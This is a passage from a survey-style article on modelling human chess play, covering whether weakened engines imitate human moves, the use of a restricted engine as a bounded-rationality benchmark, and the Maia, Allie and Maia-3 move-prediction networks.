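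The alternative is to measure difficulty by how people perform. Lichess already does this for puzzles, whose ratings rise when players fail to solve them. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024) presents GlickFormer, a network that estimates this rating from the puzzle itself, so a new puzzle could be rated before anyone attempts it. Unlike a player in a game, though, a puzzle solver knows in advance that there is something to find.

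In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) asked whether positions that are equal for an engine are also equal for people in ordinary games. He selected 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluated within 10 centipawns of zero, and collected 16.1 million instances of Lichess players reaching them in October 2025. For each position, he calculated the "skew", which is the difference between White's actual results and those predicted from the players' ratings.

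Some skew would appear by chance, so Park randomly divided the players' accounts into two groups and checked whether the skew in one predicted the skew in the other. The slope relating the two would be zero if the skew were all chance, and one if each position had a fixed skew measured without error. It was 0.69, and close to one after a correction for measurement error. The relationship held within families of related openings, so it wasn't simply that some openings suit White. The October skews also predicted those of June 2026, with a slope of 0.90.

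Most of the skews are small, typically about two percentage points of White's score. But 71 positions favoured the same side by at least five percentage points in both groups, equivalent to a rating lead of about 50 points. The largest skews were equivalent to 150 rating points or more. Some of these positions are tactical, where one would expect an engine and a person to differ, but others are quiet. Checking with another engine wouldn't have revealed the problem, since Leela also rated all but one of the 1,661 positions as roughly equal.

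Thinking times show the same pattern. In the positions with the larger skews, players on the unfavoured side took about 4.2 seconds over their move and players on the favoured side about 2.5, while the figure in comparable neutral positions was 3.2. The difference could arise because one side has the harder task, or because people choose their openings. Those who steer for a certain position may have studied it at home, in which case they would move quickly and score well even if their side is no easier to play. Park can't separate the two explanations using games in which players chose their own openings, and plans an experiment that assigns people at random to play both sides.

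## Whether weakened engines play like people

The engines that researchers use to grade human moves are usually far stronger than the players. Most people who play against an engine want a fairer opponent, so programmers have long looked for ways to weaken engines until a person can sometimes beat them. If a weakened engine also chose the moves that people of its strength choose, researchers would have a ready-made model of human play, which they could also use to show how well anyone could play with limited calculation.

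### Ways to weaken an engine

The most common way to weaken an engine is to limit the depth of its search. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, Lichess offers eight computer opponents, each with its own depth limit. Programmers can also weaken an engine that learns through self-play by stopping its training early.

A third method makes the engine choose weaker moves on purpose. Stockfish has such a setting, where the user enters a target rating. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* that the engine then evaluates several candidate moves at a shallow depth and adds a random bias, which sometimes lifts a weaker move above the best one. In *Strategies for weaker play levels*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, a programmer posting as brtzsnr first tried damaging parts of the search and the evaluation. This lowered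 the engine's rating by at most 300 points, which was not enough, so the programmer also switched to choosing among several candidates.

A weakened engine's target rating is only a rough guide to its strength. Flick and colleagues had Stockfish 15.1 play at nominal ratings of 1320, 2000 and 2500, though the lowest setting actually ran at 1350, the program's minimum. In direct matches the higher settings were stronger, but the results didn't fit a consistent Elo scale, on which the gap between the lowest and highest settings would equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. Win and draw rates also differed between two set-ups with the same settings. The engine had 10 milliseconds per move, and a faster processor searches more positions in that time. In later experiments with Stockfish 19, they fixed the number of positions searched instead of the time.

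Players have complained for years that weakened engines feel wrong. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes an engine that often gives up a piece early and then plays with a grandmaster's technique. In feedback collected for *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a player rated 1139 wrote that Lichess's Stockfish, at a suitable level, "makes really bizarre moves, even catastrophic". These are anecdotes, and in 2020 McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg could find no quantitative evidence either way.

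### Matching moves across ratings

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth from 1 to 15, and 8 versions of Leela from different stages of its training. They built nine test sets, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. Each set contained about 500,000 positions from 10,000 games in which both players were in that band. For each version, they plotted how often it chose the same move as the human player at each rating level.

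A weakened engine that played like people of a certain rating would match the moves of players at that rating most often, so a graph of its accuracy against player rating would peak there. Suppose half of players rated 1100 fall for a certain trap, but only a tenth of players rated 1900 do. A program that imitates the weaker players falls for it too, so its accuracy in this position drops from 50% to 10% as the ratings rise. A program that imitates players rated 1500 would fall for some traps and avoid others, so its accuracy would peak in the middle. If weakening an engine made it play like weaker people, each reduction in strength should move the peak to a lower rating.

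None of the engines did this. The table gives the highest accuracy of some versions and the band in which each reached it. The numbers after Leela's name are ratings on its developers' internal scale, which can't be compared with Lichess ratings.

| Version | Highest accuracy | Players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
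| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

Across all the test sets, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version matched the strongest players best. At depth 15 it matched players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than players rated 1100. Any program that looks for good moves should show this pattern, since stronger players find good moves more often. If the shallow versions had made beginners' mistakes, they would have matched weaker players more often than stronger ones.

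Search depth was also only weakly related to how accurately the engine predicted human moves. Depths 11, 13 and 15 differ considerably in playing strength but matched them almost equally often. Depth 5 did worse than depth 1, and the paper doesn't explain why. For players at almost every level, the best predictor was one of the strongest versions, even though it plays far better than they do.

Many commentators had described AlphaZero's style as more human than that of older engines. Leela's 46% match rate gives this some support, because no version of Stockfish did as well. But Leela's match rate barely changed with the players' ratings. The 2700 version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The weaker versions matched weak players slightly better than strong ones, as a model of weak play should, but they matched so few moves at any level that a strong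 version still predicted beginners' moves much better.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also counted how often the programs agreed with one another:

| | Stockfish, depth 1 | Stockfish, depth 15 | Leela 1000 | Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | – | 45% | 23% | 47% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 45% | – | 23% | 47% |
| Leela 1000 | 23% | 23% | – | 28% |
| Leela 3200 | 47% | 47% | 28% | – |

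Reducing Stockfish's depth from 15 to 1 changes more than half of its moves. The shallow version agrees with the deep one about as often as it agrees with Leela 3200, a different engine. The two strong programs chose the same move 47% of the time, and the two weak ones only 23%. The weak pair may not be equally weak, but there seem to be many ways to play badly, and how an engine does so seems to depend on how its programmers weakened it. The Maia networks, each trained on human games from a different rating band, agreed with one another on at least 65% of moves, so human players of different strengths seem to have more in common.

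The accuracy figures probably overstate how closely engines' mistakes resemble people's. Accuracy rose when one move was much better than the rest, and it tended to rise with the quality of the move the person played. Much of the agreement therefore comes from positions in which the person played well, which show little about whether a weakened engine errs as people do.

The test also used different games for each rating band, so part of a curve's slope may come from differences in the positions that players of different strengths reach. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg didn't test Stockfish's target-rating setting, which uses a random bias. Flick and colleagues cite that paper when they warn that a strength-limited engine's errors are not human errors, but its evidence concerns depth limits and early stages of training. Random errors would probably match people's moves even less often, unless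 they happened to fall where people go wrong.

Both engines have also changed since 2020. Stockfish has switched to a neural network, and Monroe and colleagues report that a new network design has made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger. Their 2026 comparison of move-matching accuracy includes neither engine, so the figures of 41% and 46% may be out of date. The curves should still rise, because an engine that looks for the best move will agree more with people who find it more often.

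### Grandmasters and an engine of similar strength

Economists have used a weakened engine as a standard for how well a decision maker could do with limited powers of calculation. Perfect play is too strict a standard for this, so Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, used an engine about as strong as the players. They reasoned that it has similar limits but doesn't get tired, nervous or short of time.

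Their data are 106,391 moves from 1,982 tournament games played between 2014 and 2017. All players were rated at least 2500, the level required for the grandmaster title, and each had at least two hours per game. The data exclude each player's first 15 moves.

They then graded every decision in three steps.

First, a strong engine, Stockfish 8 at depth 21 (rated about 3150), grades the human move. In an example from the paper, the engine puts White 0.95 pawns ahead if Black makes the best move, which is with a knight. Black captured with the queen instead, and White's advantage rose to 1.14, so Black's move scores −0.19.

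Second, a restricted engine, Stockfish 8 at depth 12, chooses a move in the same position. It plays at a rating of about 2700. The strong engine evaluates this move in the same way. Suppose the move would have scored −0.05.

The third step is to subtract the engine's score from the player's. Here the result is −0.19 − (−0.05) = −0.14, so the player did worse than the restricted engine. If the engine's move had scored −0.30, the result would be +0.11 and the player would have done better. A result of zero means the two did equally well, though not necessarily with the same move.

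Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It measures how far the player's move and the restricted engine's move each fall short of the strong engine's choice, then compares the two shortfalls. Using the strong engine alone would penalize players for missing things that anyone of their strength would miss. The strong engine is still needed to tell whether a player who chose differently from the restricted engine chose better.

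The player and the restricted engine had equal scores on about 60% of moves. *On the Causes and Consequences of Deviations from Rational Behavior* (2020), the paper's first version, reports that the player did better on 17.5% of moves and worse on 22.3%, and counts both as departures from the benchmark. It then estimates how the chance of a departure changes with the circumstances, comparing moves by the same player in the same game. The table gives these changes in percentage points, and an asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically different from zero at the 5% level.

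| Circumstance | Any departure | Player does better | Player does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by more than half a pawn | +8.0 | +0.1* | +7.9 |
| Behind by more than half a pawn | +0.6* | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| One more hour left on the clock | +1.4* | +3.9 | −2.5 |
| Ten more moves already played | −1.9 | −1.8 | −0.1* |
| More complex position | +2.8 | +1.2 | +1.5 |

The first two rows show effects relative to a roughly level position. Complexity is the time the strong engine needs to reach depth 21, which averages 30 seconds. The complexity row shows the effect of an extra 10 seconds.

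#### Being ahead or behind

Grandmasters seem to relax when they are ahead and play their best when they are behind. Zegners and colleagues suggest that players may work harder to avoid a loss than to increase a lead. They also suggest that a player who is ahead may choose a simpler move to reduce the risk. The engine would score that move lower even if it made the win more certain.

Regan's warning about positions that engines score as exactly 0.00 gives another reason to doubt the result, because about one position in six had that score. When Zegners and colleagues left these positions out, players who were ahead still did worse than the engine more often than players in level positions, but by 4.5 percentage points instead of 7.9. Players who were behind still did worse than the engine less often than those in level positions, but they no longer did better than it significantly more often.

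The other problem comes from comparing moves within a game. A player who was level and is now behind has usually made at least one mistake while level. The moves from the level part of such a game therefore include bad ones almost by definition, and the later moves look good by comparison. Similarly, a player who has lost an advantage has usually made mistakes while ahead. The paper argues that comparing players with the restricted engine rules out effects of this kind. But the engine's choices never affect which position comes next, so the mistakes that change the state of the game are always the player's.

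Their own check suggests that this matters. They repeated the analysis without restricting the comparison to moves within one game, and controlled for ratings instead. Subtracting the change in worse moves from the change in better ones gives a single measure of the results. In the main analysis, being ahead lowers this measure by 7.8 points and being behind raises it by 5.5. In the check, being ahead lowers it by 2.9 points and being behind lowers it by 2.5. They describe the two sets of results as broadly similar, but the effect of being behind changes sign.

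#### Time pressure, fatigue and complexity

The result for time pressure is more convincing. With an extra hour on the clock, players beat the restricted engine more often and fell short of it less often, and both results held in the check. Players also did worse in the ten moves before move 40, at which they would receive more time. The effect was smaller for stronger players. Replacing Stockfish with Komodo gave similar results.

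The paper uses the number of moves already played as a measure of fatigue. Later in the game, players found better moves than the engine less often, but they didn't play worse moves than the engine more often. Tiredness might explain this, but so might the positions. With fewer pieces on the board, a search to depth 12 may miss less, leaving players fewer chances to improve on the engine's move.

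In complex positions, both kinds of departure became more common. Players' results became more varied, but on balance hardly worse than the engine's.

### Fast decisions and good decisions

According to the paper's abstract, faster decisions depart from the engine benchmark more often and yet turn out better. The paper's estimates support the claim that they turn out better, but contradict the claim that they depart more often. Each extra minute a player spent on a move raised the chance of a departure by 2.2 percentage points, of which 0.7 points were moves better than the engine's and 1.5 were worse. Faster moves therefore departed less often and were slightly better on balance.

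Zegners and colleagues attribute the quality of fast moves to intuition and experience, which let an expert see the right move at once. Fast moves were better than slow ones only because they fell short of the engine less often. They also beat the engine less often, whereas they should have beaten it especially often if intuition were superior to the engine's calculation.

A simpler explanation is that players slow down when they are unsure, as the amateurs in Anderson and colleagues' study presumably did. In an easy position, a grandmaster finds the right move in seconds and the restricted engine also finds it, so their scores are equal. The estimates account for complexity only as measured by the engine's search time.

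Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter returned to this question in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), analysing 80,359 moves with Stockfish 14. They dropped the restricted engine and checked whether the player had chosen the engine's best move. Each extra minute of thought lowered the chance of choosing the best move by 2.27 percentage points. The effect shrank to 1.64 points after they allowed for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position, and the gap between the best and second-best moves, which is small when the choice is hard.

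The difficulty of a position, as far as an engine can measure it, thus accounts for part of the effect. Difficulty may account for more of it, because engine evaluations are a poor measure of what people find hard. In Park's study of openings, players took longer over some positions than others, though Stockfish evaluated all of them as equal.

Sunde and colleagues explain what remains with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person collects noisy evidence about the options and decides once the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. Thinking for longer brings more evidence, which by itself improves the decision. But people stop early when the evidence is clear and keep going when it isn't, so long decisions are mostly the ones the person struggled with.

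Suppose a grandmaster faces two positions that an engine considers equally difficult. One resembles a game the player studied last year, so the player moves after 20 seconds, with a 90% chance of finding the best move. The other is unfamiliar. The player's chance of finding the best move would be 40% after 20 seconds and 60% after ten minutes, so the player takes the ten minutes. In the game records, the fast decision looks better than the slow one (90% against 60%), although the extra time raised the player's chances in the second position by 20 percentage points.

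The data can't show how a player would have done with less thought, so they don't support advising anyone to decide faster. In fact, among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock did better, by about 3.6 percentage points for each extra hour. An experiment could separate the effect of thinking from the effect of difficulty by randomly assigning players' thinking time.

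### What a departure from the engine means

Zegners and colleagues need the restricted engine to represent a decision maker with human limits but no human biases. The first version of their paper called its play fully rational, and the second called it "cognitively bounded rationality". Under either description, they must assume that players depart from the engine as often as from the ideal it represents, whatever the circumstances. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

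McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that limiting an engine's search depth can reduce it to a person's strength without making its choices more like that person's. Similar strength therefore doesn't show that the engine and the player have similar limits. A depth-12 search may miss an idea that takes 15 plies to work, while a grandmaster who has seen the pattern before finds it at once. The grandmaster may also overlook a short sequence that no engine would miss. Zegners and colleagues would count both as departures from the engine's choice, but the engine's weakness causes the first.

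Zegners and colleagues chose a fixed search depth so that they could detect how people adapt their thinking to the position. But a fixed depth is not the most sensible way to use limited powers of calculation. Someone who thinks hard about critical positions and plays routine ones quickly is using scarce time well. If bounded rationality means making the best use of limited resources, some of people's departures from the benchmark may be more rational than the benchmark itself.

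The two studies conflict only partly, because they examined different players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's main tests covered amateurs rated 1100 to 1900 in mostly quick games, while Zegners and colleagues studied professionals with hours to think. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg extended their tests to players rated 2500, strong engines matched the moves of strong players better. The restricted engine is probably a better model of a grandmaster than any weakened engine is of a beginner. The 60% of moves with equal scores don't show how good a model it is, because different moves can have the same score.

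Some of the estimates also depend less on the engine than others. The restricted engine chooses the same move however much time the player has left, so its peculiar errors could distort the result for time pressure only if players short of time tended to reach different kinds of positions, which the analysis partly accounts for. But complexity affects the restricted engine directly, so a rise in departures may mean that people play differently in complex positions, or that a depth-12 search does.

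The check with Komodo shows that the results don't depend on Stockfish's way of evaluating positions. It doesn't show whether they depend on the depth limit, because Komodo was also limited to depth 12. Testing that would require a benchmark of equal strength weakened in some other way, such as a version of Leela from early in its training.

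## Models trained to predict human moves

The alternative to weakening an engine is to train a network on moves that people made. A weakened engine still looks for good moves but finds fewer of them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg asked "What move will a human play?", and then what a human of a particular rating will play, whereas engine programmers ask which move a player should make. Since 2020, the best models have improved from predicting about 52% of human moves to about 57%.

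### Maia: one network for each rating band

Maia is an AlphaZero-type network whose policy learns from human moves instead of search results. For each position, training penalises the network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the move the person played. The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave that move 50% and 3.00 if it gave it 5%. To keep the average penalty low, the network has to give each move a probability that roughly matches how often players of the rating it trains on choose that move in similar positions.

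McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained each of the nine networks on 12 million games from 2017 to 2019 and held out the games of December 2019 for testing. The networks were small. A much larger one predicted only slightly better and needed far more computing power. The table shows where five of the nine reached their highest accuracy.

| Network | Highest accuracy | Players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
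| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1300 | 51.8% | 1400 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1700 | 52.7% | 1800 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Each network's accuracy falls on both sides of its peak, a pattern that none of the weakened engines showed. Most of the peaks are slightly above the rating band the network was trained on, probably because stronger players are easier to predict. The decline is small enough that even the lowest accuracy, 46% when the 1900 network predicted players rated 1100, equals the best result of any engine at any level. Most of what a Maia network learns therefore applies to players across the whole range.

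When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a search of ten simulations to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no difference. A search can rule out a natural-looking move because of a reply that the human player never considered.

### Why no model can be right every time

Suppose players rated 1500 often reach a certain position, where 40% of them move a knight, 35% move a bishop and 25% push a pawn. A model that must predict a single move does best by always predicting the knight move, which is right 40% of the time. Even a model that estimates all three percentages exactly can't exceed that accuracy. The highest possible accuracy on a whole test set is the average, over all its positions, of the share of players who choose the most popular move.

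Nobody can calculate this limit directly for ordinary games, because most middlegame positions occur only once in the records, and one player's move doesn't show how often other players would have chosen each option.

The limit also depends on what information the model is given. Suppose the players in the example reached the position after one of two equally common moves by the opponent. After the first, they choose the knight, bishop and pawn moves 70%, 10% and 20% of the time. After the second, they choose them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time. The overall shares are still 40%, 35% and 25%, so a model given only the board can't exceed 40% accuracy. A model that is also given the opponent's last move can predict the knight move in the first case and the bishop move in the second, and will be right 65% of the time. Adding the clock or the player's identity could raise the limit in the same way.

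Accuracy depends only on whether the move a model rates most likely is the one the player chose. Suppose model A gives the three moves their true probabilities, while model B gives the knight move 80% and the other two 10% each. Both rate the knight move most likely, so both have an accuracy of 40%, even though B gives only 10% to a bishop move that a third of players choose.

Likelihood separates the two because it depends on the probability p that the model gave to the move actually played. The usual calculation averages −log p over all the positions, as in Maia's training. Raising e to the power of that average gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely moves that would produce the same uncertainty. Some researchers report its inverse, the geometric mean of the probabilities.

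| Score | Model A (true probabilities) | Model B (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Geometric mean probability | 34% | 23% |
| Ordinary mean probability | 34.5% | 38% |

The ordinary mean, in the last row, can mislead because it ranks the overconfident model above the correct one. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports this mean as "expected accuracy". A model can raise it just by exaggerating the probability of the move it rates most likely, whereas likelihood is highest in the long run when a model gives the true probabilities.

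The choice between accuracy and likelihood as a score matters most for mistakes. A good model will seldom rank a blunder as the most likely move, so accuracy doesn't reward it for assigning a common blunder a realistic probability, but likelihood does.

### Maia-2: one network for all ratings

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so their predictions can vary erratically from one rating to the next. One network may predict that players will find the right move, the next that they will make a serious mistake, and the one after that that they will find the right move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It has 23 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 92 million for the nine Maia networks together.

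The first part of Maia-2 extracts a set of features from the board alone. The second part combines these features through attention, an operation that compares a query from each element of the input with the other elements and gives the most weight to those that match best. Maia-2 adds the players' ratings to the queries. If the player's rating changes from 1100 to 1900, the network extracts the same features from the board but combines them differently. Maia-2 groups ratings into 100-point categories, with a single category for everyone above 2000, so it can't distinguish a strong amateur from a grandmaster.

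Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million Rapid chess games, giving extra weight to games between players of unequal strength, which Maia's training had left out. They tested it on games from December 2019, as in the original Maia study.

| Players | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
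| Above 2000 | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| Average | 48.8% | 51.4% | 51.3% | 53.3% |

"Maia-2: A Unified Model for Human-AI Alignment in Chess" reports that accuracy in predicting human moves rose by almost two percentage points, from 51.4% to 53.3%. But the lower figure comes from using one Maia network for all players, and Maia's developers intended each network for players near its own rating. Using the best of the three Maia networks for each group of players gives an average of 52.4%, which reduces the gain to 0.8 points. A version of Maia-2 trained only on the data available to Maia averaged 52.7%, so the new design alone accounts for perhaps 0.3 points.

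Maia-2's advantage is clearer when the models are compared by likelihood. On a separate set of positions with Stockfish evaluations, its perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best Maia network. This means that the geometric mean probability it gave to the move played was about 25%, versus 21% for the Maia network. Tang and colleagues also compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and Maia 1900 gave to the moves people played, and found that Maia-2's advantage was most pronounced for mistakes.

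#### Do the predictions change coherently with skill?

To test for the jumps, Tang and colleagues fed each position to the model at every rating level and recorded the probability it gave to the correct move. They call the treatment of a position monotonic if this probability rises with each step up in rating. Maia-2 treated 27% of positions monotonically, and the Maia networks about 1%.

A position passes a looser test if the model predicts an inferior move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. About 22% of positions passed with Maia-2 and 17% with Maia. This gap is much smaller than the one on the strict test, which suggests that many of the strict test's failures came from small random dips. Networks trained separately will differ slightly by chance, and one such difference is enough to make a position fail the strict test.

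These tests measure how smooth the model's predictions are, but they don't compare those predictions with how players at each rating performed in the same position. People don't always improve smoothly. Anderson and colleagues found positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and a perfect model would fail the monotonic test in those positions. Tang and colleagues say they wanted a design that encourages coherence without enforcing it, so that real differences of this kind could remain in the predictions.

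Because Maia-2 is a single network, it can also be tested by changing one rating and holding everything else fixed. Changing the player's own rating altered its predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%. If the model is right, people adjust their moves only slightly to their opponent's rating. The separate Maia networks for players rated 1100 and 1900 disagreed more often, on 35% of moves. The 22% and 35% figures come from different test positions, but part of the disagreement between the separate networks probably came from training them separately rather than from differences between the players.

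### Allie: a game as a sequence of moves

Allie, the model presented in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, predicts the next chess move from the moves before it, as a language model predicts the next word of a text. Its vocabulary has 1,968 possible moves, each written as a starting and a destination square, plus a few markers for things such as ratings and the time control. Allie gets the list of moves played so far but never the board, so it has to infer where the pieces are.

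The model learned to choose legal moves almost perfectly. Its first choice was legal in practically every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves, which are unlike anything in its training data. The figure fell to 96.6% in random positions where the king was in check and few moves were legal.

Allie has 355 million parameters. Its developers started from GPT-2, an early language model trained on text, and trained it further on 91 million blitz games from 2022. In place of rating categories, they used two learned markers, one for a rating of 500 and one for a rating of 3000, and mixed them for the ratings in between:

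e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.6, so the marker is 60% weak and 40% strong. Players rated 1500 and 1505 get almost identical markers, so the model can use what it learned from one to predict the other's moves.

Allie predicted 55.7% of the human moves in its developers' test set, and 55.9% with an optional search intended mainly to make it play better. It also predicts thinking times and game results. Its accuracy varied a good deal with the kind of decision. It predicted 74% of castling moves and 87% of pawn promotions. Accuracy also improved as the game went on and rose sharply near the end.

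Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, trained models much simpler than Allie. They use only the last four moves to predict the fifth, based on how often such sequences occur, and have no information about the rules or where the pieces are. Unlike Allie's, their accuracy fell from the opening into the middle of the game. It was lowest at about 50 plies, where few sequences are familiar and players have many options. Allie's better predictions late in the game therefore seem to depend on working out the position.

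Even these simple models captured differences in skill. Zhong and colleagues trained one model for each of seven rating groups, then assigned each new game to the group whose model gave its moves the highest probability. Using only the first 16 plies, this method placed 32% of games in the correct group, compared with 14% for random guessing.

Allie's developers also trained variants to see what limited its accuracy. Halving the number of training games lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and halving the model's size lowered it by 1.2. Doubling the size raised it by only 0.3. They concluded that the supply of games was the main limit, and that a dataset ten times larger would be hard to collect. The next improvement came from changing how the network represents the board.

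### Maia-3: squares as tokens

Allie is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which processes its input in units called tokens. Allie's tokens are moves. Monroe and colleagues argue that this wastes computation, because there is some evidence that such a model reconstructs the whole board at every token. In Chessformer, the design they used for both Maia-3 and the newer Leela network, the tokens are the 64 squares. Each token in Maia-3 records which piece stands on its square in the current position and in each of the previous seven, along with both players' ratings.

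It is hard to represent how the squares are related in the network. Language models usually use the distance between two words, but squares that are far apart on a chessboard can still be closely related. For example, a1 and h8 are opposite corners, yet a bishop on one may attack the other. The relationship also depends on where the pieces are, since the diagonal between them hardly matters if no piece can move along it.

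Chessformer handles this with what Monroe and colleagues call geometric attention bias. In each attention operation, the score that determines how much square i draws from square j has two parts:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + bᵢⱼ

The first part is ordinary attention. It compares the query of one square with the key of another, and d is the length of those vectors. The second part, b, is the geometric bias. The network calculates it by compressing the whole board into a short summary and using that summary to mix a set of learned patterns that each link certain pairs of squares. The links can therefore change with the position. In one example from the paper, White has a rook on c1. Ordinary attention highlights the important pieces on the board, and the bias highlights the squares a rook's move away. Together they highlight a pinned black knight on c5.

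The network chooses a move by scoring every pair of starting and destination squares, with some extra scores for pawn promotions. This again follows the way pieces move, whereas Allie has to learn 1,968 separate labels.

Monroe and colleagues tested the geometric bias by replacing it with two standard ways of encoding position in a model of about 5 million parameters. Accuracy was 55.4% with the bias and 54.7% and 54.6% with the alternatives. A 3-million-parameter model with the bias did as well as the larger models without it. Maia-3 reached 56.6% with 23 million parameters and 57.1% in its full version, which has 79 million.

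Increasing model size improved prediction accuracy several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Monroe and colleagues explain this by separating error caused by inconsistency among the players, which no model can remove, from error caused by what the model has failed to learn. Weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50%, however large the network. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to learn, so a better network can still improve accuracy. The levelling off is good evidence that these models are nearing their limit at low ratings, but it doesn't prove that models with other information couldn't exceed 50%.

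### Comparing the models on one test

Later papers have used the test set compiled for Allie, which samples about 18,000 blitz games that people played on Lichess in 2022, with roughly equal numbers from each 100-point rating band. After the usual filters for openings and time trouble, 884,049 positions remain. Move-prediction accuracy measured on these positions has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points.

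| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The test suits some models better than others. Allie's training games came from the same year and the same speed of chess as the test. Maia's were older and included slower games. Tang and colleagues describe training Maia-2 on Rapid games, for which Lichess keeps separate ratings. Siu and Istead compared most of these models again on three sets of positions, using a version of Maia-2 for blitz. The scores they report on Allie's test set differ somewhat from the original scores.

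| Model | Allie's blitz games | Sample of Maia's test games | Maia-2's Rapid games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 50.4% | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| Maia-2 (blitz version) | 52.3% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.0% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| Allie | 56.4% | 57.3% | 56.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column. Allie leads Maia-2 by more than three points even on Rapid games, which Allie wasn't trained on.

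The experiments by Monroe and colleagues help explain why Maia-3 does so much better than Maia-2. Their 5-million-parameter model, when given only the current position, scored 54.0%. That is two points above Maia-2, which uses the same input and is more than four times as large, so this part of the gain must come from the new design or the training data. Adding previous positions raised the score by another 1.4 points, and increasing the size to 79 million parameters added the last 1.7.

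### What recent moves reveal about people

If people chose their moves from the board alone, as the rules almost always allow, showing a model the previous positions would not improve its predictions. Monroe and colleagues trained separate 5-million-parameter models with different amounts of history:

| Previous positions shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 55.4% |
| 31 | 55.4% |

The useful information in a game's move history is in the last few moves. Including history improved predictions most for weak players, and the benefit shrank steadily as ratings rose. Tang and colleagues had left history out of Maia-2 because they believed its effects were "anecdotally small", but in Maia-3 it improved predictions almost as much as making the network sixteen times larger.

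Recent moves may help in two ways. They may show what the player is thinking about, such as a plan already under way or a threat the opponent has just made. This would fit Anderson and colleagues' finding that the blunder rate in a position can depend on the opponent's last move. Or they may show what kind of player it is, since someone who has just missed a simple threat is likely to miss another. If the second explanation were the main one, 31 positions should have helped more than seven, because a longer record reveals more about the player. They didn't, which is some evidence for the first explanation, though the network may have been too small to use the extra information.

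Published accounts disagree about whether the original Maia used history. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg write that they gave it the previous 12 plies and that this raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Tang and colleagues also describe earlier models as taking six board positions. But Monroe and colleagues list Maia as having no history, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* says it relies on the current position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built the networks and measured the effect, so their account is the better source on the 2020 model.

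It is less clear which version the shared test measured. Monroe and colleagues took Maia's 51.6% from Allie's developers, who don't say whether they gave Maia the earlier moves. If they didn't, the figure could be as much as 3 points too low, and Maia would be ahead of Maia-2. The score suggests they did, since it falls within the range of peak scores that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported with earlier moves included. But the two tests used different games, so this is weak evidence.

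The 3-point benefit of including earlier moves in Maia is about twice the 1.4 points that Monroe and colleagues found. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe their comparison as Maia "with no history provided", so they may have withheld the earlier moves from a network trained with them. That would probably hurt performance more than training a network without them from the start.

### General-purpose language models

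GPT-3.5 did better than Maia and Maia-2 on the shared test, although OpenAI trained it on general text and did not design it for chess. Its training text presumably included many game records. To get a prediction, researchers give it the record of a game so far and let it write the next move.

Allie's developers may have underestimated GPT-3.5. Their published prompt describes a game between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. If they used those names throughout, they were asking the model to continue a game between two world champions when the real players were mostly amateurs. Siu and Istead put the players' real ratings and the time control in the prompt. GPT-3.5 was then 1.4 points behind Allie on Allie's test set, compared with 2.0 in the original test, and less than a point behind on the sample of Maia's games.

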